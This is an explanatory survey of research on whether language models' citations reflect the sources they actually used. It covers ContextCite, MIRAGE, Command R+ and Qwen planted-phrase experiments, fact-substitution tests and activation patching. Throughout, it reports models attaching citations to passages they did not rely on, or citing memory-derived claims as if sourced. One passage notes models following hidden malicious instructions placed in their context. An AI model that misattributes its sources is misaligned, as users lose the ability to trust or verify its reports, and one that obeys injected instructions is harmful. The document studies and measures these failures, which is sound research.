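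### Measuring influence with ContextCite

A post-hoc method can look for influence directly by rerunning the model on altered inputs. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed around context ablation, does this in five steps:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets of the sources, each source having an even chance of staying in.
3. For each subset, compute the probability *p* that the model would write the original statement, keeping the earlier part of the answer fixed.
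4. Convert each probability to a logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources are present. Each source's weight is its score.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weights and sets many of them to zero. This works because usually only a few sources matter to a given statement. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 subsets were enough.

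Here is an invented example with three passages. A user asks when a bridge opened, and the model answers "1931 [2]". Passage 1 gives the year 1931, passage 2 says "the early 1930s", and passage 3 describes the paint. With three passages there are only eight subsets, so all of them can go into the fit:

| Passages kept | Probability of "1931" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 3 alone | 0.02 | −3.9 |
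| 2, with or without 3 | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| 1, with or without 3 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.96 | 3.2 |

When a fit includes every subset, ordinary regression gives each passage the average logit with it minus the average without it. For passage 1 this is

(2.0 + 2.0 + 2.9 + 3.2)/4 − (−3.9 − 3.9 − 2.2 − 2.2)/4 ≈ 5.6

The weight is about 1.4 for passage 2 and less than 0.1 for passage 3. A LASSO penalty that takes 0.1 off each weight reduces the three weights to 5.5, 1.3 and 0. ContextCite would therefore cite passage 1, although the model itself cited passage 2 while writing. In this example, the citation added afterwards reflects influence more accurately.

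Random subsets also help when sources overlap. Suppose passage 2 also gave the year, and either passage alone raised the probability to 0.95. Deleting only one of them would change nothing, but some subsets omit both, so the regression gives each passage a weight of about 3.4. The equal weights can't show which passage the model used when both were present. Random subsets also don't solve the problem of memory, which can keep all the weights small even if the model used a passage.

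Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summarization and question answering by deleting the sources it ranked highest and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. Using 32 subsets of the sources, it matched or beat the alternatives, including semantic similarity and attention weights, which measure how strongly the network draws on each input word. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The test favours methods based on deletion, but deletion is a reasonable check on whether a source mattered.

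ContextCite can also identify text that influenced a response without supporting it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The main drawback is having to run the model dozens of times. A smaller model can replace the original, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that its scores match the original's less closely. *SelfCite* later used ContextCite to produce training examples so that a model could learn to write such citations itself.

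### Tracing influence inside the model with MIRAGE

Qi and colleagues developed MIRAGE, which needs fewer reruns but requires access to the model's weights. It works on a finished answer in two steps.

First, it looks for words that the passages affected. At each position in the answer, MIRAGE compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the passages:

shift = KL(probabilities with passages ‖ probabilities without passages)

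KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The version that needs no calibration data keeps words whose shift is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average.

To find the cause of each shift, MIRAGE then identifies the word the model would have preferred without the passages and takes the difference between its probability and that of the word the model wrote. It computes the gradient of this difference, which measures how much a small change to each word in the passages would alter it. The passage words with the largest gradients determine the citation. In one example, the model wrote "smaller" where it would otherwise have written "PC", and MIRAGE traced the choice to the word "few" in passage 1.

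To compare MIRAGE with inline citation on the same text, Qi and colleagues had two 7-billion-parameter chat models answer ELI5 questions with citation markers, then removed the markers and used MIRAGE to assign new ones. Citation F1 rose from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr and from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2, though Llama 2's precision fell. They scored the citations with TRUE, so even here the scores measure support. The models had not been trained specifically to cite and left more than half of their sentences without a marker, which made their inline citations easier to improve on.

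One disagreement between TRUE and MIRAGE is more informative about influence. When asked about library alarms, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms, and cited passage 3, which says only that a code stops a siren that has already gone off. TRUE accepted the citation, but MIRAGE found no passage with enough influence to cite. In another sample, Zephyr wrote that the code cancels the alarm, and MIRAGE did cite passage 3.

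The first answer looks like post-rationalisation and the second like real use of the passage, but Qi and colleagues didn't delete passage 3 to check. MIRAGE's cut-off is also relative to the rest of the answer, so a sentence can go uncited only because the passages affected other sentences more. Conversely, an answer written almost entirely from memory will usually still have a few words above the cut-off.

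## Command R+ and the planted-phrase test

In April 2024 Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, released Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite documents in its context. In *Cohere Introduces Command R+*, chief executive Aidan Gomez (2024) promised that inline citations would reduce made-up content and make answers verifiable. To support this, Cohere had people compare the model's summaries with those of rival models on 250 documents and requests, grading fluency, citation quality and usefulness together. A summary could win that comparison even if the cited text had not influenced it.

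Wallat and colleagues chose Command R+ for their study of post-rationalisation. They expected a model that writes its own citations with the passages in its context to be more faithful than a system that adds citations later, so the choice made the study a fair test of citation training.

### An uncited draft, then a cited copy

According to the model card, Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus*, Cohere taught the model to cite through a mix of supervised and preference fine-tuning, using a specific prompt template. By default the template asks for four things in order:

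1. List the documents that are relevant to the question.
2. List the documents with facts that a good answer should cite.
3. Write the answer without any citations.
4. Write the answer again, with tags around each phrase that comes from a document and the number of that document.

In the card's example, a user asks for the biggest penguin in the world, and the model is given two short documents, one on the emperor penguin's height and one on its habitat. The model lists both documents in steps 1 and 2, then drafts two sentences. In step 4 it repeats those sentences word for word, citing the first document for "tallest" and the height, and the second for "lives only in Antarctica". It correctly leaves "or biggest" uncited, because neither document contains the word "biggest".

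This procedure combines evidence-first and post-hoc citation. The model shortlists documents before it writes, but it can still use other passages or its memory in the draft, and it adds the tags after the sentences are finished. A faster mode, which the card describes as less accurate, skips the draft and writes the tags straight into the answer.

The final citations often differed from the shortlist. In Wallat and colleagues' study, 820 answers cited every document on the list from step 2, 522 cited only some of them, and 12 cited documents that weren't on it. In another 76 cases, the model declined to answer and cited nothing. The researchers see this mismatch as a reason to question the citations, but it is a weak one, because a draft may not need every document on the shortlist.

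### Moving a phrase to another passage

Their main experiment tests the second of their two conditions for a faithful citation, the one about irrelevant additions to the context. They used Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, and took 1,444 of them. For each question they searched Wikipedia in pieces of 100 tokens and gave Command R+ the five best passages. The test then ran as follows:

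1. Collect an answer with citations.
2. Copy a cited phrase from the answer and append it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase.
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage in the context.
4. If the phrase appears in the new answer, check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

The planted phrases have a median length of four tokens. For example, Command R+ answered a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* with "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then appended the name to passage 5, which was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, so that the passage ended "we also meet at a time when that Carl Weathers". In the second run, the model cited passages 1, 2 and 5 for the name.

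Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in three kinds of passage. One kind was random passages, which came from searches for other questions. Each was added to the context as a sixth passage. For the other two kinds, the altered passage replaced the original.

| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase appears in the new answer | Model cites the planted passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
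| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant in step 1 but never cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited, but for another phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues overstate these results when they say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited, in a set of cases designed to attract a citation. The experiment can't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

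The rates also exclude the cases in which the phrase did not reappear, about a third of the total. These cases have no citation to compare, so excluding them makes sense, but it raises the rates. As a share of all cases, the rates would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

A more serious problem is that the test has no control. Language models often choose each word partly at random, so a second run can produce different citations even when the context hasn't changed. Wallat and colleagues don't report a setting that would rule this out, and they didn't run the altered contexts without the planted phrase. Some of the 273 passages in the middle row might have gained a citation even without it.

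### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan added the missing control in September 2026 by repeating the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model. They used it as the baseline for three search agents trained by reinforcement learning, none of which did detectably better. They prompted the model to answer only from five numbered passages, end each sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer.

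The researchers took the four consecutive words with the most letters in each cited sentence and appended them to another passage. They then ran the model again, found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original, and checked whether it cited the altered passage. They counted every case, whether or not the four words reappeared in the new answer.

One test question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Qwen answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from the actor's Wikipedia article, which mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, "Christmas with the Joker", and didn't mention Ledger or the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ran Qwen again. It gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its context.

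To isolate the effect of the planted words, they subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

effect = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

Their main variant uses a passage that the search returned but the model didn't cite. The second term is then zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original context exactly. Qwen always picked the most probable next word, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence.

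To plant words in an unrelated passage, they had to swap that passage into the context, and the swap could have had an effect of its own. They therefore also ran the swap without planted words. Across Qwen and the three agents, the unrelated passage gained a citation in only 17 of these 7,625 runs.

These are Qwen's results after subtraction, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Unrelated passage | Passage cited for another sentence |
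|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

In the main variant, planting the phrase moved about one citation in seven on Natural Questions and HAGRID, one in eleven on QAMPARI and one in thirty-four on RAGTruth. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero on all four datasets. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia, and the model gives longer answers on it. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences lowers the rate. The rate on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

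The result in the last column would have looked much stronger with a looser count and no control. Suppose an answer has two sentences, the first citing passage 2 and the second citing passage 3. The researchers plant words from the first sentence in passage 3, and the model gives exactly the same answer. The second sentence still cites passage 3, so anyone who only checks whether the planted passage is cited somewhere in the answer would count this as a success for the plant.

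Counted this way, Qwen cited the planted passage in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words the figure was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan selected only passages that the answer already cited. Subtracting this baseline gives a negative effect on every dataset, between −10 and −21 points. The table uses the stricter count, which includes only cases where the first sentence now cites passage 3. Only RAGTruth has enough questions in this variant for a reliable estimate.

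The 55% that Wallat and colleagues report for the same kind of passage doesn't have this fault, because they checked the citation on the planted phrase itself.

### Why 57% became 14%

On Natural Questions, when phrases were planted in a retrieved passage that had not been cited, Command R+ then cited that passage in 57% of cases and Qwen in 14%. At face value, Command R+, which was specially trained to cite, did much worse.

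The citation format probably explains much of the gap, although neither study tested this. Command R+ can attach several documents to one phrase and cites three on average, so it could add the planted passage and keep the genuine ones, as it did for Carl Weathers. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so the planted passage had to displace the original to be cited.

The planted text also matched Command R+'s citations more closely than Qwen's. Researchers planted the whole of each short phrase that Command R+ tagged, but only four words of each sentence that Qwen cited. The studies counted cases differently too, and including every case, as Khan and Bhuyan did, lowers the Command R+ figure from 57% to 39%. An unknown part of that 39% would have occurred without any planting.

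The two models are close on unrelated passages, with 12% for Command R+ and 10.8 points for Qwen, so the gap comes almost entirely from passages related to the question. Wallat and colleagues used only passages that Command R+ had judged relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite. A model that cites freely may well cite a passage it already considers relevant once the planted phrase appears in it.

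None of this shows whether citation training made Command R+ easier or harder to mislead. Finding out would require comparing the same model before and after the training. Cohere has since retired the version that Wallat and colleagues tested (*Announcing Major Command Deprecations*, 2025). One of the replacements learns to cite in a similar way. *Command A* (2025) describes supervised training on example responses with citations, followed by preference tuning.

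### Could the model just be following instructions?

Khan and Bhuyan raise an objection to their own interpretation. Once the words are planted, the passage does contain them, so a model instructed to answer from the passages and cite them might cite that passage just to follow those instructions. A person in a hurry might do the same. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies.

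This explanation fits the Heath Ledger case fairly well. The cartoon summary is about the Joker, and the planted phrase makes it end with "Heath Ledger plays the". A charitable reader could complete the sentence, although the passage still doesn't mention the film. More generally, a passage already about the right subject may lack only the name or date that the planted phrase supplies. Obedience could therefore explain a good deal of the 57% and 55% for Command R+, whose format let it cite the planted passage without giving up a better one.

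The objection is much weaker for unrelated passages. A Nixon speech ending in "Carl Weathers" gives no evidence that Weathers played Apollo Creed. On the four datasets, Qwen's rate for unrelated passages was still about half to three-quarters of its rate for retrieved ones. Obedience also doesn't explain why Qwen would switch its citation from a passage that fully supports its sentence to one that contains four words of that sentence.

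As a further check, Wallat and colleagues repeated the question in the 679 cases where Command R+ had cited a planted passage, with only that passage in the context. The model produced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the kind of passage, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when given only the passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most planted passages did not contain the claim.

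That conclusion is reasonable, and reading the passages would probably support it, but the numbers support it less strongly than they seem to. The model usually failed to reproduce the phrase from its original sources too, so its failure to do so from a planted passage is weak evidence. Wallat and colleagues had expected a higher rate from the original sources. They suggest that the model's answers are unstable and that some of the original citations were unfaithful.

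### Reporting accuracy and reliance

The results for unrelated passages are good evidence of a problem with reporting accuracy. The model made much the same statement and the genuine source was still in the context, but the citation changed because a few matching words had been planted in an unrelated passage. In those cases, the model chose its citation partly by where the words occurred, which is a poor guide to where the statement came from.

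This doesn't make the original citation wrong, since Qwen may well have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article the first time. The test also doesn't prove that the planted passage had no influence in the second run. Khan and Bhuyan describe it as a source the model did not use, but their experiment shows only that the model would have given the same answer without it. The planted words could have been a redundant cause, alongside the article and the model's memory. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, because their test assumes that the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

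*How Do LLMs Cite?*, which shares an author with the original experiment, reports on the internals of a different model. That model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether names in the document matched names in the question, a shortcut that planted phrases might trigger.

The test shows even less about reliance, because the researchers never remove or alter the passage that supports the answer. Qwen could repeat "Heath Ledger" in the second run and attach the wrong marker whether it got the name from the passage or from its training.

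In the runs with a single kind of source, Command R+ produced the phrase two to three times as often from the passages it had originally cited as from the planted passage alone, which suggests that the original passages contributed to some answers. Another possible explanation is that the model declines to answer more often when its only passage is irrelevant.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the same Qwen model on another set of factual questions and measured its reliance on the passages by altering the supporting facts in them. Of the 426 claims they could classify, 8.2% came from the model's memory, and all of those carried a citation. For most of the rest, Qwen repeated the false value the researchers had inserted.

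## Changing a fact in the source to see whether the answer follows

Instead of planting phrases elsewhere, Abbas and colleagues changed the supporting fact itself. Their test has four steps:

1. Ask a question with five retrieved passages in the context, and find a number, such as a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. Replace that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
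3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false number, count the claim as coming from the context. If it gives the original number, count the claim as coming from memory.

They discarded answers that gave neither number, which made up 19% to 24% of the records. They also skipped numbers that appeared in the question, because the model could read them there regardless of what the passages contained.

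One question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The researchers changed the film's year in the passages from 1977 to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that Jerry Reed played the character in *Smokey and the Bandit* (1977) and cited three passages, none of which now contained that year. The test counts this claim as memory-based, but that label applies only to the year. The actor's name, which answers the question, could still have come from the passages.

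The same model did follow the passages when they wrongly dated the first iPhone to 1967. It answered that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967.

### How often the old value came back

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on 800 ASQA questions with six general-purpose chat models. They used ALCE's standard prompt, which includes two examples of cited answers.

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate | Memory-based claims with a citation | Context-based claims with a citation |
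|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The last two columns show that the four models above 1.5B attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their memory-based claims, about the same share as for context-based claims. A reader therefore can tell almost nothing about whether a number came from the passages by seeing that it has a citation.

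The memory rate rose with size in the Qwen family, although the confidence intervals for the 3B, 7B and 14B models overlap. Model family mattered at least as much, since Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B. There is too little data to compare results on other kinds of question. Few answers on ELI5 and QAMPARI contained a number to edit, and Qwen2.5-7B made only four memory-based claims on ELI5 and three on QAMPARI.

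Qwen2.5-7B's memory rate also rose with the number of demonstrations in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the citation format, and that a model that cites more readily makes more citable claims that could be wrong. This explanation is incomplete, because extra claims would increase the total as well as the number from memory. The demonstrations may instead have changed which answers included a date.

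This result suggests that showing a model examples of cited answers doesn't necessarily make it rely more on its passages. It doesn't establish that citation training makes models rely more on memory, because it comes from one model and one random choice of replacement values, and demonstrations in a prompt don't change a model's weights.

### Titles that gave the answer away

In the first version of the test, the researchers edited the body of each passage but not its title. A passage might then contain the year 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that took its answer of 2016 from the title was using the context, but the test counted the answer as memory-based.

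Abbas and colleagues found the mistake when people checked a sample of labels. The checkers disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and 15 of those disagreements had this cause. Depending on the condition, 31% to 95% of the claims first labelled as memory-based still had the true value visible in a title or in the question. Correcting the procedure lowered every rate:

| Model | Questions | Memory rate, first version | Memory rate, corrected version |
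|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |

The uncorrected rates all fell between 12% and 22%, which the researchers at first took for a stable finding across datasets. Other experiments that swap facts in passages could have the same fault. Even the corrected version may leave indirect clues, such as a person's birth year and age, from which a model could work out the original date.

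### When the model objected

Qwen2.5-14B often gave a third kind of response, in which it questioned the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error in the information provided. Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as an objection if it contained both the planted and the original value and questioned the source. They found 140 objections from this model, about a quarter of its records, but only five from Llama-3.1-8B and one from all the smaller Qwen models together.

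About four-fifths of these objections concerned a year that was not in the future and conflicted only with the model's prior knowledge.

The researchers counted these answers as context-based because they assert the planted value. This choice is debatable, since the model plainly used its memory too. Excluding the objections would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%, so the size of the increase from 7B to 14B depends partly on this choice.

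The same ambiguity appeared when three graduate students judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the students attributed the answer to memory and the test attributed it to the context. In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. If the students are right, the test undercounts answers from memory. The students judged only Qwen2.5-14B, so agreement may differ for models that seldom object.

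### Where the original answer came from

The test measures what a model does when a passage contradicts its memory, whereas in the original question the two usually agreed. Wallat and colleagues warned that a model could take a fact from the original passage but fall back on memory once the passage changes.

The size of the edit shows that this matters. Abbas and colleagues moved the dates by different amounts and measured the memory rate each time:

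| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The models always picked the most probable next token, so the original answers were the same in all three rows. Edits made later can't have affected how those answers were produced. If the test identified where the answers came from, the rate should have stayed about the same, but for Qwen2.5-7B it more than tripled. The test therefore partly measures how believable the false date is. Abbas and colleagues concede this and say that "resistance to contradicting evidence" would be a better name for the quantity. They regard the smallest edits as the closest to testing where an answer came from.

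The test can also err in the other direction. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but it still switched to the false value after the edit for 191 of them. It may have written the original value from memory and used the passage's value only when the two disagreed. The reported rates are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for how many original answers came from memory.

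In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) make the related criticism that experiments setting memory against context fail to separate the source of an answer from the way a model resolves a conflict. They instead built examples in which only one source was available. In some, the model had memorized a name that the passage omitted, and in others the name appeared only in the passage. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the source from the model's internal states as it began its answer. The probe reached an F1 of about 0.92 on new examples.

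When memory and context could both supply the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. This suggests that models usually take the answer from the context even when they could answer from memory. But the figure is hard to verify because no independent record shows which source the model used. The probe was also less reliable when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer, and its score fell to 0.72.

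Value substitution is more convincing as a test of what happens when an organisation updates its documents. When dates were changed by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the old date in about one in 22 decided cases. This rate is a useful measure of reliance even if we don't know where the original answer came from.

### Detecting memory-based claims without an edit

Editing passages and asking again is slow, and it works only for claims with a suitable value to replace. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested whether scores that are quicker to compute could predict the labels. They compared the scores by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen memory-based claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen context-based one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, 35 memory-based claims and 390 context-based ones form 13,650 pairs, and a detector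 with an AUROC of 0.79 ranks about 10,800 of them correctly.

| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| Passage deletion | The largest fall in the claim's likelihood when one passage is removed | 0.61 |
| ConSens | How much the passages change the likelihood of the whole sentence | 0.70 |
| Token-level contrast | How much the passages change the model's prediction at the disputed value | 0.79 |

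ContextCite, which deletes random subsets of the context, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model the researchers ran it on. Deletion removes support for a value without supplying an alternative, whereas substitution forces the model to choose between two values.

The token-level contrast compares the model's uncertainty at one position with and without the passages:

contrast = H(next token | question, answer so far) − H(next token | passages, question, answer so far)

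H is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when it spreads it widely. If a model has already learned that a film came out in 1977, its entropy is low even without the passages. Adding them can lower it only a little, so the contrast is small and the detector flags the claim as suspicious. The method does better than ConSens mainly because it scores the date alone, instead of averaging over a sentence in which most words carry no information about the source.

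A small contrast shows that the model knew the date, but not that it used its memory. Of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages, 13.2% were memory-based, compared with 2.9% of the rest, so whether the model knows a claim helps predict the label. But among the known claims, where a detector would be most useful, the AUROC fell to 0.65.

In practice, the number to examine also wouldn't be identified in advance. When the researchers scored every candidate number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. On all six models, more than half of the flagged claims were context-based, even when the detector flagged only the most suspicious ones. Flagging would be worthwhile only if missing a memory-based claim did much more harm than questioning a sound citation.

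### Whether support checks are blind by design

Abbas and colleagues attribute the entailment model's failure to the structure of the problem. A language model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes a support check. They tried four entailment models and took their similarly poor results as confirmation.

The explanation is right for ordinary use, where the passages usually agree with the model's memory, but it does not explain this experiment's results, because the researchers had removed the original values from the passages. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory-based claims cited a passage that contained the claimed value, while 96.5% of its cited context-based claims did. A good support check should have separated the two groups easily. Instead, the entailment model gave the memory-based claims a higher average score, 0.33 against 0.21. The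 context-based claims scored low even though nearly all of them cited a passage containing the claimed value, so the entailment model seems to have been poor at judging support of any kind in these texts.

Other research shows that verifiers can detect small factual changes, though some often miss them. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) paired each claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, only one of which supported it. A classifier trained on an earlier fact-checking dataset changed its verdict on only 56% of these pairs. Training that included such pairs raised the figure to 86%.

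More recent models do better. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on pairs from the same collection that differed only in a number. The model judged 91% of the individual cases correctly without special training and 98% after training on similar examples. But the evidence was a single sentence, which is easier to check than a set of retrieved passages.

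Checking citations against whole web pages is harder. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as judges of a long report with deliberate errors and misleading citations. The models' F1 scores for factual support were only 0.65 to 0.75.

Abbas and colleagues also didn't try the verifier that Gao and colleagues use in ALCE among their four. That verifier has 11 billion parameters and comes from *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking factual consistency. A stronger verifier would probably catch many of the contradictions in the edited passages. But it would still accept a remembered date that matched an unedited passage, so better support checks can't solve the original problem.

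### Letting a model cite its own knowledge

Another approach is to have the model mark when it uses memory. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme for this, RAEL (Rational Attribution and Elaboration), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*. The model reviews the documents, draws on its memory, writes a list of references and then answers. Each reference is either an extract from a document or a statement from memory with a confidence score.

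For example, a user asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. One document says it was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but no document names the capital. The model quotes that document as reference 1 and writes "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam" as reference 2, with a confidence of 0.8. It answers "Amsterdam" and cites both references.

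Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on examples in this format, most of whose text GPT-4o had written. To set the target confidence, they had the model being trained write several passages on the question from memory and counted how many contained the correct answer:

confidence = passages with the correct answer / passages written

Four correct passages out of five would give 0.8. The training also put extra weight on the references, confidence scores and citation markers, which make up few of an output's tokens.

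Training helped Llama-3.1-8B even on questions that it could answer but whose answers were not in the retrieved documents. Its accuracy on these was 62%, compared with 49% when the researchers only prompted it to follow RAEL. The extracts it cited supported its sentences more often (59% against 43%), while support from its own statements hardly changed (73% against 72%). Support from its own statements is easy to achieve, because the model writes both the statement and the sentence that cites it.

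Shen and colleagues took questions that a document answered but the model apparently couldn't answer from memory, and looked for cases where the model presented the answer as its own knowledge. They call this "plagiarism", since the model had presumably reworded the document. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of such references was 14.3% with prompting and 5.4% after training. For the 70B model, it fell only from 11.1% to 10.5%. Training therefore made the smaller model's source labels more accurate in this respect, unless the model knew some of these answers after all.

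RAEL's labels would be more credible if models had an internal record of where their answers came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for such a record. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a question. They then altered the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and asked whether the answer had come from "context" or "knowledge".

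After the models had answered, removing or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed their reports. When the researchers copied in the cached question and answer from a run where the wording of both was the same but the document was different, the report matched that other run every time. The models were therefore drawing on information cached while they answered, not just comparing the finished answer with the document.

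That trace may record only that a relevant document was present. When the document said that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported "context", although they could answer "Paris" without it. Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish evidence the models used from evidence that was only available. The same uncertainty applies to RAEL when a fact is both in a document and in the model's memory.

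Value substitution could partly test RAEL's labels. If the labels are accurate, editing a document should usually change the statements that cite it but not those attributed to memory. Shen and colleagues scored support, factual accuracy and confidence, but did not edit the documents in this way.

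## How Llama 3.1 8B decides to add a citation

Editing a passage can show whether the answer changes with it, but not how the model comes to write "[1]". To study that step, Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, to cite a document in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They then traced which of the model's internal components make it more likely to open a citation bracket.

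### Copying activations from one run to another

Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each token separately. After the final layer, the activation at the last token determines what the model writes next.

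Activation patching tests what an activation does by replacing it with one from another run. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a model continues "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researchers then save an activation from layer 20 during a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and rerun the Colosseum prompt with that activation in place of the original. The model now writes "Paris", so the saved activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

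Van Dort and Heuss also ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with a distractor that had the same structure but different names. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the distractor might be "Lima is the capital of Peru". They prompted the model to use and cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. The expected outputs are therefore "Kampala [1]" with the relevant document and "Kampala" with the distractor.

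The two runs part at the token after the answer, where the model writes either "[" or a full stop. The researchers measured its preference by subtracting one raw score (logit) from the other:

logit difference = logit of "[" − logit of "."

They then expressed the effect of each patch as a share of the gap between the two runs:

score = (patched difference − distractor difference) / (relevant difference − distractor difference)

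Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document, which makes "[" about 55 times as likely as the full stop, and −2 with the distractor, which makes the full stop about 7 times as likely as "[". If copying one activation from the relevant run into the distractor run raises the difference from −2 to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the patch restored half of the gap.

Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the distractor run into the relevant one, to see what breaks the citation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions can give different results. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and the behaviour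 survives damage to just one.

### From "Uganda" to the bracket

In the Kampala example, the process starts with "Uganda", which appears in both the document and the question. The MLP in the first layer enriches the model's representation of the word in the document, and later components pass this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded the same in both runs, yet swapping the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that this activation marks the country as one that the document mentions.

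Many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the decision. Restoring any one of them typically closed only 10% to 30% of the logit gap, but disrupting certain heads had a large effect. Disrupting head 8 in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the logit gap. In the invented example above, losing 60% of the gap would lower the difference from 4 to 0.4, and the model would still narrowly prefer "[".

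Citing was therefore easy to disrupt and hard to induce. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this pattern for behaviours that need several components at once. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model cites only if several checks all succeed.

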